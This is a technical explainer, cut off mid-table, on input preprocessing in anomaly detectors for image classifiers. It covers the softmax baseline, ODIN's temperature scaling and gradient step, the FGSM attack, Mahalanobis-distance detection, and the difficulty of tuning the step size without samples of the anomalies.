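# Input preprocessing in anomaly detectors and why it limits real-world use

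## What anomaly detectors do and what input preprocessing means

An anomaly detector flags inputs that a trained neural network has no good basis for handling. The network is usually an image classifier, which sorts each picture into one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on animals labels every picture as an animal, even when it shows something else, and often does so with high confidence. For each picture, the detector determines whether to use the classifier's answer or have a person or a backup system take over. Some detectors first make a tiny change to the picture, calculated from the network itself, and then evaluate the changed copy. Researchers call this step input preprocessing. It can make anomalies easier to detect, but someone has to choose the size of the change beforehand, and every picture takes extra computation.

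### Normal, unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

Suppose the classes are animals. A new photograph of a panda is in-distribution (ID) because it comes from the same kind of source as the training pictures. A photograph of a car is out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, gives this example.

An adversarial input is a picture that someone has deliberately altered to make the network misclassify it. In the standard illustration, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a change too faint to notice makes the network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, make intent part of the definition and observe that researchers in this field look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

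A car and an altered panda are both anomalies, but only the panda has a correct answer on the list, and any person looking at the picture would still give it.

Researchers define "in-distribution" differently. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the right label. Valdenegro-Toro's university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), use a narrower definition, under which dogs of a breed missing from the training set are OOD. Whether a detector is right to reject such a dog therefore depends on the definition. Researchers also grade anomalies by difficulty. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane and bird, pictures of other everyday objects are near-OOD, while handwritten digits and textures are far-OOD and easier to detect.

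### Why a classifier is confident about things it has never seen

For an input x the network computes one number fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The probabilities always add up to one, and there is no entry for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits. If a photograph of a panda produces logits of 5 for panda, 2 for gibbon and 1 for bear, panda gets a probability of 94%. If a photograph of a car produces logits of 1, −2 and −3, the evidence for every animal is far weaker, but panda still gets 94% because the differences are the same.

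The exponential in softmax also means that a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a great deal. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

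*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect this in some conditions. It covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows in proportion to the factor, and the top probability approaches 100%. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and the evidence for images is experimental.

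Better classifiers have not solved the problem. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that a network's accuracy on normal pictures did not reliably predict how well detectors worked on it.

### From a score to a decision

Most of the detectors in question are post-hoc, meaning that a developer adds them to a finished network without retraining it. The detector gives each input a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold δ. If the score is above δ the detector accepts the input as normal; otherwise it raises the alarm. (Some authors let high scores mean "anomalous", which reverses the comparison and changes nothing else.)

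Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score of this kind, the highest class probability:

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

The highest probability can be worthless as a measure of confidence and still be useful for ranking pictures. If unfamiliar pictures average 91% and familiar ones 99%, a threshold between the two catches many anomalies. This method, later called the softmax baseline, needs no extra training and no second run of the network, and it is still the usual standard for comparison.

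To see how researchers measure success, suppose a detector scores 20 normal pictures and four anomalies. Eighteen of the normal pictures score between 0.95 and 0.99, one scores 0.80 and one scores 0.60. The anomalies score 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. If the threshold for accepting a picture is a score of 0.80 or higher, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 normal pictures, or 95%.

| Anomaly's score | Accepted as normal? | Normal pictures that score higher |
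|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | 18 of 20 |
| 0.70 | no | 19 of 20 |
| 0.50 | no | 20 of 20 |
| 0.40 | no | 20 of 20 |

The detector misses one anomaly in four, so its false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR) is 25%. Its true negative rate (TNR) at the same setting, the share of anomalies it catches, is 75%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random normal picture scores higher than a random anomaly. Here that happens in 77 of the 80 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 96%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still miss a quarter of the anomalies when it accepts 95% of normal pictures.

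These figures treat normal inputs as the positive class, as we do throughout this report. Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as the positive class. Swapping the classes doesn't change the AUROC, but it does change the meaning of "FPR at 95% TPR". Under their convention, it is the share of normal pictures rejected when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. In the invented example, that would be 10% instead of 25%, from identical scores.

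The softmax baseline does fairly well on these measures but leaves plenty of room for improvement. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 95% with a CIFAR-10 network and photographs of scenes as anomalies, and 85% with an MNIST network and typeface characters. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues measured 85% for far-OOD pictures and 76% for near-OOD ones.

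### A small step along the gradient

The gradient of a score with respect to the input gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed. Input preprocessing uses this gradient to change the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights. Computing the gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the score and a backward pass to calculate how the score depends on each pixel value.

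If no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε, the change that raises the score most, to a first approximation, moves every value by the full ε, up where the score's gradient is positive and down where it is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this to explain why invisible changes can have large effects. With n pixel values and an average gradient of size m, the score rises by about ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if ε is 0.007, as in the paper's ImageNet demonstration, and we assume m is only 0.001, the score rises by about 1.05. If the score is the gibbon logit minus the panda logit, that nearly triples the odds of gibbon against panda. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score largely cancel.

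Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one such step to harm the prediction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss that training reduces, θ is the network's weights and y is the true label. The loss is high when the network gives the true label a low probability, so a step that raises it makes an error more likely. On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people can still read them. The softmax baseline uses low confidence to detect errors, so it is unlikely to catch errors made with this much confidence. Later attacks are stronger than FGSM.

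Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) reversed the step in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their detector, ODIN, changes each image in the direction that raises the probability of the class the network already predicts, which requires no true label, and then scores the result. They named the change to the image "input preprocessing", and ε is its perturbation magnitude.

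Preprocessing helps only if it raises the scores of normal pictures more than those of unfamiliar ones. If a normal picture of a panda goes from 0.90 to 0.97 and an unfamiliar picture of a car from 0.88 to 0.89, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.08, which makes it easier to set a threshold between them. Once the detector accepts a picture, the classifier can label the unaltered original, so preprocessing does not reduce classification accuracy. Hein and colleagues pointed out that a step towards greater confidence cannot expose inputs so far from the training data that the network already assigns them almost full confidence.

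### Other things that go by the same name

"Preprocessing" has several other meanings in this literature. The most common is resizing images and normalising their pixel values to suit the network. All kinds of detectors depend on this step, and it has no bearing on whether an input is anomalous.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses "preprocessing" in a more misleading way. One of its main findings is that "simple preprocessing methods" can achieve the best score, but these methods are PixMix and CutMix, forms of data augmentation that blend or splice pictures during training and leave test pictures unchanged. The benchmark groups ODIN with the post-hoc detectors. On near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-10, PixMix reached an AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 86.9% for the softmax baseline and 77.5% for ODIN, so the finding is not evidence for ODIN's gradient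 step. The 2023 version (Zhang and colleagues) uses the term "data augmentations" and keeps "input preprocessing" for ODIN.

Some defences against adversarial inputs also change pictures before classifying them, to try to remove the attack. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested methods including JPEG compression, cropping and reducing the number of colour levels. Averaging a network's predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40–60% of attacked ImageNet pictures, when the most that could be expected was 76%. These transformations aim to produce a correct label. They don't warn of an attack or use the network's gradients. Guo and colleagues preferred transformations with no usable gradient because they are harder for an attacker to get around.

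### What a detector may need to know in advance

Someone has to set a detector's adjustable numbers before it goes into service. The threshold is easy to set using only normal pictures, by choosing the value at which 95% of them pass. Choosing ε is harder because the aim is to separate normal pictures from anomalies, and the obvious way to check the separation requires examples of both.

Samples of the anomalies are therefore the first thing a detector may need. Liang and colleagues had them because they set aside 1,000 pictures from each OOD collection they tested. But a deployed system may meet almost anything, and samples of one kind of anomaly may not represent another. Valdenegro-Toro gives a related warning that a detector trained directly on chosen OOD pictures tends to do well on those and fail on others. Researchers have been slow to study tuning without anomaly samples. As late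 as February 2026, *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) stated that nobody had yet treated the problem formally.

If a detector uses different settings for OOD and adversarial anomalies, its developer may also need to know which kind to expect, but incoming images aren't labeled as one or the other.

A developer who knows which attack produces the adversarial inputs can generate as many samples as needed. FGSM, for example, needs only the network and some labelled normal pictures. No comparable method produces a representative sample of everything that is not an animal. But this advantage depends on the attacker using the attack the developer expects. Guo and colleagues object to defences that assume a particular kind of adversary, because the adversary can change the attack.

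Detectors differ in whether they alter the input before scoring it, whether tuning them requires samples of anomalies, and how much computation each decision takes. The softmax baseline leaves the input unaltered, needs no anomaly samples for tuning, and takes a single forward pass. A detector with a gradient step typically needs a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass on the altered copy. These properties can vary independently. A developer might choose ε from normal pictures alone, and a detector that never alters the input might still need anomaly samples to tune its other settings, or be slow for other reasons.

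## ODIN: changing the input before scoring it

ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) works on an already trained classifier and makes two changes to the softmax baseline. It divides the logits by a large number before applying the softmax, and it slightly adjusts the input image before computing the final score. The main published results combine both changes, so isolating the effect of the image adjustment takes some care.

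### The procedure

ODIN handles each incoming picture x in six steps.

1. A forward pass gives the logits fᵢ(x). The largest one determines the predicted class.
2. The softmax, with every logit divided by a number T called the temperature, gives a score for that class.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient of the logarithm of this score with respect to every pixel value.
4. Each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score.
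5. A second forward pass gives the logits of the altered copy x̃, and the same softmax gives its score.
6. If the new score is above the threshold δ, ODIN accepts the picture as normal. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

The formula for the score in steps 2 and 5 is

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

and the formula for the altered copy in step 4 is

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The two minus signs cancel, so the step moves the input in the direction that increases S. At T = 1, −log S is the usual training loss with the predicted class in place of the true label, so the formula is FGSM with its direction reversed.

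The change is too small to see. An ordinary digital picture has 256 levels of brightness for each colour, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical ε of 0.0014 is about a third of the gap between levels.

Neither change affects the classifier's prediction. The label still comes from the unaltered image, and dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature doesn't change which one is largest.

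### What the temperature does

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Liang and colleagues mostly used T = 1000, which makes the probabilities almost equal. A ten-class classifier then gives each class close to 10%, and the scores of different pictures differ only many places after the decimal point. These small differences are enough for detection, which depends only on the scores being in the right order.

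High temperatures change how inputs rank by score. Suppose a classifier trained to recognize dogs, cats and trucks labels both a normal photograph of a dog and an unfamiliar picture as "dog".

| Picture | Dog logit minus cat logit | Dog logit minus truck logit | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dog | 2.5 | 12 | 0.924 | 0.3349 |
| Unfamiliar | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.943 | 0.3341 |

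At T = 1 the unfamiliar picture scores higher. The exponential makes the score depend almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the second-highest, and this gap is small for the dog because dogs look like cats. At T = 1000 the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 7.25 for the dog and 3.5 for the unfamiliar picture, so the dog scores higher.

Liang and colleagues derive this from an approximation that holds when T is large. Let U₁ be the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ the average of the squared gaps. The score then rises and falls with

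U₁ − U₂/(2T)

Normal pictures tend to have a larger U₁, which raises their scores. For a given U₁, they also tend to have a larger U₂, because some classes resemble each other and others do not, and the larger U₂ lowers their scores. Raising T shrinks the U₂ term, and once that term is negligible, raising T further has no effect. In the ODIN experiments, the gains faded above a temperature of about 100, and the ODIN paper proves that the error rate settles at a constant as T grows.

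Temperature can't restore information that the softmax discards. The panda and the car in the previous section had different logits but identical gaps, so they get the same score at any temperature.

### Why a small step can separate pictures

As the previous section explained for FGSM, such a step raises a score by about ε times the average size of the gradient times the number of pixel values. The average size times the number of values is simply the sum of the absolute gradients, so for the logarithm of ODIN's score

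log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁, the 1-norm, is that sum. Without the logarithm, the step multiplies the score by the exponential of ε times the gradient norm.

If a normal picture with a gradient norm of 200 and an unfamiliar one with a norm of 50 both score 0.50 at T = 1, no threshold can separate them. A step with ε = 0.0014 multiplies the normal picture's score by exp(0.28), or 1.32, which raises it to about 0.66. The same step multiplies the unfamiliar picture's score by exp(0.07), or 1.07, which raises it to about 0.54. Any threshold between 0.54 and 0.66 now separates the two. At T = 1000 the gradients are roughly a thousand times smaller, but so are the differences between scores, so the argument still holds.

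The algebra shows only that pictures with larger gradients gain more. Whether normal pictures have larger gradients depends on the trained network, so Liang and colleagues measured it. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient norm tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 pictures than for most of the unfamiliar ones, even among pictures with equal scores. They don't prove that this must happen, and an anomaly with an unusually large gradient would also gain from the step.

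A large ε makes detection worse because the approximation holds only for small steps. In the example, the formula gives the normal picture a probability above 100% once ε passes about 0.0035. The real score levels off below 100% while the unfamiliar picture's score keeps climbing, so the gap closes again. At high temperatures the scores are far below 100%, but the gradient still changes as the picture changes, so a direction computed at the starting point becomes unreliable. Liang and colleagues saw detection get worse at large ε and thought this was the likely reason.

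### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main experiment used two kinds of image classifier, a DenseNet with 100 layers and a Wide ResNet with 28. Liang and colleagues trained each on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. As anomalies they used TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, and two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN. They shrank these images to the size of the CIFAR ones ("resize") and, for TinyImageNet and LSUN, also made versions by cutting out a patch of that size ("crop"). The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, first for the softmax baseline and then for ODIN.

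| Anomalies | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 34.7 → 4.3 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 40.8 → 7.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3 → 8.7 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6 → 3.8 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
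| iSUN | 37.2 → 6.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 82.7 → 57.3 |

The fall from 34.7% to 4.3% is the figure in the paper's abstract. ODIN improved on the baseline in every cell and let through at most 1% of pictures made of random noise. But the gain depends heavily on the network. ODIN with the Wide ResNet still missed 23.4% of the same cropped TinyImageNet pictures, although that network was the more accurate classifier of the two.

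The Wide ResNet's AUROC also changed much less than its FPR. With iSUN as the anomalies, the FPR roughly halved while the AUROC went from 92.5% to 93.7%. The settings were chosen to minimize FPR on sample anomalies, which may explain part of the difference.

### Anomalies that resemble the training data

Shrunken photographs of bedrooms and churches don't look much like CIFAR pictures, so Liang and colleagues also ran a harder test. They split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 to serve as anomalies. On a DenseNet, ODIN lowered the FPR from 84.1% to 81.1%, so it still accepted about four in five pictures from the classes left out of training. The same network's FPR on cropped TinyImageNet fell from 72.9% to 22.7%. On two Wide ResNets, ODIN's FPR for the held-out classes was only slightly lower, at 78.3% and 78.4%.

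The DenseNet produced very similar outputs for a picture of an apple from the training classes and a picture of a red pepper from the held-out classes. A detector that works from those outputs therefore has little information to tell the two apart.

ODIN has done worse in later tests. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) ran it on a CIFAR-10 network from the OpenOOD benchmark with six sets of anomalies. Its average FPR was 63.8%, compared with 37.2% for the softmax baseline. The increase was largest on photographs of house numbers, where the FPR rose from 25.8% with the baseline to 68.6% with ODIN. On TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets, it rose from 43.3% to 75.4%. The two detectors performed almost equally on handwritten digits.

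Chen and colleagues blame the preprocessing. They say it raises the network's confidence in near-OOD pictures but does little for normal pictures, which already have high confidence, whereas ODIN depends on normal pictures gaining more. This would not explain the result for house numbers, which the benchmark counts as far-OOD. The comparison also doesn't isolate preprocessing, because ODIN changes the temperature too. The energy score, another detector based on logits, leaves the picture unaltered and also did worse than the baseline in the same test, with an average FPR of 48.2%, so part of ODIN's loss may not come from preprocessing.

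### Choosing ε with samples of the anomalies

All of ODIN's original results depend on tuning with examples of the anomalies it had to detect. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and used them to try ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 with 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR and tested it on the rest of the same dataset, so each entry in the results table can have its own settings. They also varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000 and found that the FPR tended to stabilize above 1,000.

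The best temperature was nearly always 1000. The best ε moved around much more.

| Anomalies | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
| LSUN (crop) | 0 | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN (resize) | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
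| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
| Random noise | 0.0014 | 0.0024–0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |

(Some of the Wide ResNet values, such as 0.0011, fall between the 21 stated options, so that search must have been finer.)

Cropped LSUN is an exception. The best step size, ε, for the same pictures was zero on both CIFAR-10 networks and the largest in the table on both CIFAR-100 networks. For the 20 held-out classes, the best ε on the DenseNet was 0.0002, a tenth of the best value for most other anomalies on the same network.

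### Whether the choice of tuning set matters

If one set of anomalies gave settings that worked for all the others, a developer could tune ODIN on any convenient collection. Liang and colleagues say that the choice "appears to be unimportant" and support this with an experiment in which they tuned on one collection and tested on the others. These are the FPRs for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10:

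| Test anomalies | Softmax baseline | ODIN tuned on LSUN (crop) | ODIN tuned on any other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

Six of the seven tuning sets, including both kinds of noise, gave identical results, as expected if they all led to ε = 0.0014. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, raised the FPR on resized TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%. The settings from the other six sets, in turn, raised the FPR on cropped LSUN from 8.1% to 13.8%. The Wide ResNet shows the same pattern. Its FPR on resized TinyImageNet was between 25.5% and 27.9% when tuned on any of the other six sets and 32.9% when tuned on cropped LSUN.

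So the statement is right for most of the pairs they tried, and even the worst choice comfortably beat the baseline. But they ran this experiment only on networks trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the best ε for photographs ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and the best ε for the held-out classes was far below that range. A poor choice of tuning set would be most likely to hurt in these cases, but the paper has no cross-tuning results for them.

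The cropped LSUN column may also show what ODIN achieves with temperature alone, because tuning on that collection gave T = 1000 and ε = 0 in the main experiment. If the same settings were used here, temperature lowers the FPR on cropped TinyImageNet from 34.7% to 6.6% and the preprocessing step lowers it to 4.3%, so over nine tenths of the improvement comes from dividing the logits by 1000. The step matters more on the resized images, where it removes about half of the errors left after temperature scaling. On the Wide ResNet, it accounts for between a quarter and a half of the total gain on photographs other than cropped LSUN.

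Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, found ε harder to choose than the original paper suggests. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on three datasets, paired them with seven sets of anomalies to make 16 combinations, and searched for the best T and ε in each. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on all the data, the best ε was 0 for CIFAR-100 anomalies and 0.005 for celebrities' faces. The best ε also depended on the amount of training data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as the anomalies, it was 0.01 for a network trained on the full set and 0.1 for one trained on a tenth of it. At T = 1000, each network's best ε gave poor results on the other.

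They concluded that there is "no principled way" to set ε without OOD samples, and that an arbitrary value can make ODIN perform worse than the softmax baseline. When they had no samples, they set ε to 0, which leaves the image unchanged, and kept T at 1000. ODIN still had a higher AUROC than the baseline in 14 of the 16 combinations for networks trained on the full data, and in 13 for those trained on a tenth of it. Tuning ε and T on OOD samples left the first count at 14 and raised the second to 16.

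Other papers keep the preprocessing step and borrow a value for ε. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) uses the published T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014 without tuning, because tuning would require labelled OOD data, which its protocol rules out. That ε suited a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses 0.002 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When ODIN does badly in such comparisons, a borrowed ε may be part of the reason.

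There are also ways to tune without OOD samples. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε using only normal pictures. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) favours tuning on adversarial samples, on the grounds that this gives more realistic performance estimates.

### Two early detectors that adopted the step

The gradient step can raise any score that has a gradient with respect to the picture, not only the softmax score. Other researchers soon added it to their own detectors.

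DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, gave the classifier a second output, a number c between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence. No one can label pictures with the correct confidence, so they taught it indirectly. During training the network can ask for a hint, and its class probabilities p become a mixture with the true answer y:

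p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

A low c brings the mixture close to the right answer and reduces the classification loss, but it also increases the penalty, −log c. The total loss is lowest when the network keeps c high on pictures it can classify and lowers it on those it would get wrong. After training, the detector rejects pictures with a low c. This is not a post-hoc detector, because the network has to learn the extra output.

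Their version of the step moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises c. They chose ε on 1,000 held-out pictures from each OOD collection, as in the ODIN paper, but they pooled all five collections of photographs for testing and used a single threshold. A deployed detector faces a similar mixture. They also tested the same networks with and without the step, with no change in temperature to confound the comparison.

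For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the step reduced the FPR from 28.9% to 16.2% on a DenseNet, from 23.3% to 18.9% on a Wide ResNet and from 19.2% to 11.2% on VGG13. For networks trained on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, the learned confidence already caught about 95% of the anomalies, which left little room for improvement. The DenseNet stayed at 4.2% and the other two improved by 0.2 points or less.

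With input preprocessing, DeVries and Taylor's detector had a lower FPR than ODIN in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the setting of ODIN's best-known result, where ODIN's FPR was 7.8%.

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, treated the preprocessing step as optional. They objected to ODIN's need for OOD samples and to its additional passes through the network, which may be too slow for real-time systems. Their detector uses the output of one of the classifier's early layers. They argue that the last layers have learned to tell the classes apart, while the early ones describe more general features that normal images share whatever their class. They average the activity in each channel of the chosen layer and give the result to a one-class support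 vector machine, which learns the boundary of a group from members of that group alone.

When they do use the step, they compute it as ODIN does, from the probability of the predicted class, so it raises a different quantity from the one the detector measures. It still helped, but unevenly. For a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the FPR on TinyImageNet from 51.9% to 21.9% but made no difference on house numbers. They tuned ε on a random 20% of each OOD dataset.

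Even without the step, the early-layer detector had a lower FPR than ODIN with its tuned step in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ODIN's results were also more erratic in this experiment than in the original paper. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN accepted 50.1% of Gaussian noise images, compared with 38.2% for the softmax baseline. Liang and colleagues had reported 0.0% for ODIN on both of their CIFAR-10 networks.

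Removing the preprocessing step did not entirely eliminate the need for anomaly samples. Abdelzad and colleagues choose the layer by measuring how well each one separates normal pictures from an OOD collection. For the CIFAR networks, they used TinyImageNet, which was also one of the test sets. They report that the choice of collection hardly matters, and on their CIFAR-10 ResNet, four collections all led them to the thirteenth residual layer.

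## The Mahalanobis detector: preprocessing tuned to each kind of anomaly

ODIN judges a picture by the classifier's final output, which keeps little beyond what the network needs to choose a class. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the network's hidden layers instead. Their score is based on the Mahalanobis distance between a picture's hidden features and those of the training pictures. They kept ODIN's gradient step but used it to raise the new score, and they combined scores from several layers. In the main experiments, they tuned the settings for both steps on samples of the anomalies.

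### Measuring distance from the training data

For an input x, let f(x) be its features, the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces. Before deployment, the developer runs the training pictures through the network and computes the mean μ_c of the features for each class c. The developer also computes one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. All classes share this matrix. The score is

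M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so normal pictures should score close to zero and anomalies far below it. Computing the class means and the covariance requires only labelled training pictures.

The Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because Σ⁻¹ divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose a layer has two independent features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the mean is (0, 0) for dogs and (10, 0) for trucks.

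| Picture | Features | Ordinary distance to dogs | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dogs | Squared Mahalanobis distance to trucks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dog | (3, 0) | 3 | 3²/4 = 2.25 | 7²/4 = 12.25 | −2.25 |
| Unfamiliar | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5²/0.25 = 9 | 10²/4 + 9 = 34 | −9 |

The unfamiliar picture is closer to the dogs by ordinary distance, but normal pictures vary widely in the first feature and hardly at all in the second. The normal dog is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the unfamiliar picture is 3, which gives the unfamiliar picture the lower score.

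Lee and colleagues justify the formula with a result from statistics. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share one covariance, the probability of each class given the features has the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian. The inference is loose because other distributions lead to the same form. As evidence, they classified pictures by the nearest class mean and got accuracy close to the original classifier's. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet scored 94.1% this way and 93.6% with its softmax. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 74.0% and 77.6% for a DenseNet.

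### One altered copy for each layer

The gradient step has the same form as ODIN's, with the new score in place of the softmax:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

A small step of this kind brings the features closer to the nearest class mean.

The second addition, the layer ensemble, uses hidden layers throughout the network. Each layer ℓ has its own class means, its own covariance and therefore its own score M_ℓ. The final score is a weighted sum:

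Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

A logistic regression, a simple model trained here on labelled normal pictures and anomalies, chooses the weights α_ℓ according to how much each layer helps tell the two apart. Layers that don't help get weights near zero. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that early layers often detected LSUN and TinyImageNet pictures better than the last layer did.

The published algorithm repeats the gradient step for each layer. It finds the nearest class at that layer, computes the gradient of the distance to that class, alters the original picture and scores the altered copy at that layer alone. A detector that reads five layers therefore makes five altered copies of every picture, where ODIN makes one, so the computation grows with the number of layers.

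### What each addition contributes

Lee and colleagues measured the two additions separately on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers from SVHN as anomalies.

| Input preprocessing | Layer ensemble | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC | Settings tuned on anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 54.5 | 93.9 | none |
| yes | no | 92.3 | 98.3 | ε |
| no | yes | 91.5 | 98.4 | layer weights |
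| yes | yes | 96.4 | 99.1 | ε and layer weights |

On the same task the softmax baseline caught 32.5% of the anomalies and ODIN 86.6%.

The ensemble alone gains 37 of the 42 points that the two additions gain together, without altering the input. Adding the gradient step further reduces the share of missed anomalies, from 8.5% to 3.6%. But a developer who drops the step and keeps the ensemble still needs samples of the anomalies to fit the weights, unless every layer is given the same weight. Of the versions in the table, only the first needs no such samples, and it does much worse than a tuned ODIN. The ablation covers one network and one kind of anomaly, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

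### A separate tuning for every pair

In the standard procedure, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on 1,000 images from each pair of normal and anomalous datasets. They chose ε from 11 values between 0 and 0.2, a much wider range than in the original ODIN search, and fitted the layer weights on the same images. Each pair therefore has its own ε and weights. The detectors for house numbers and bedrooms may share a network, but they are different detectors, and choosing the right one requires knowing which anomaly to expect.

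Zhang and colleagues criticise this practice in both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector because the tuning samples come from the test datasets, which likely makes the results too optimistic. In their benchmark, they tune on anomalies from classes that do not appear in the test.

Lee and colleagues themselves object to ODIN's need for OOD samples, so they make substitutes. They attack normal pictures with FGSM, treat the attacked copies as anomalies, and choose the ε and weights that best separate the copies from the normal pictures. Then they test the detector on real OOD pictures. The table gives each detector's TNR at 95% TPR, first with tuning on OOD samples and then on FGSM samples. The softmax baseline has no parameters to tune.

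| Network and training data | Anomalies | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
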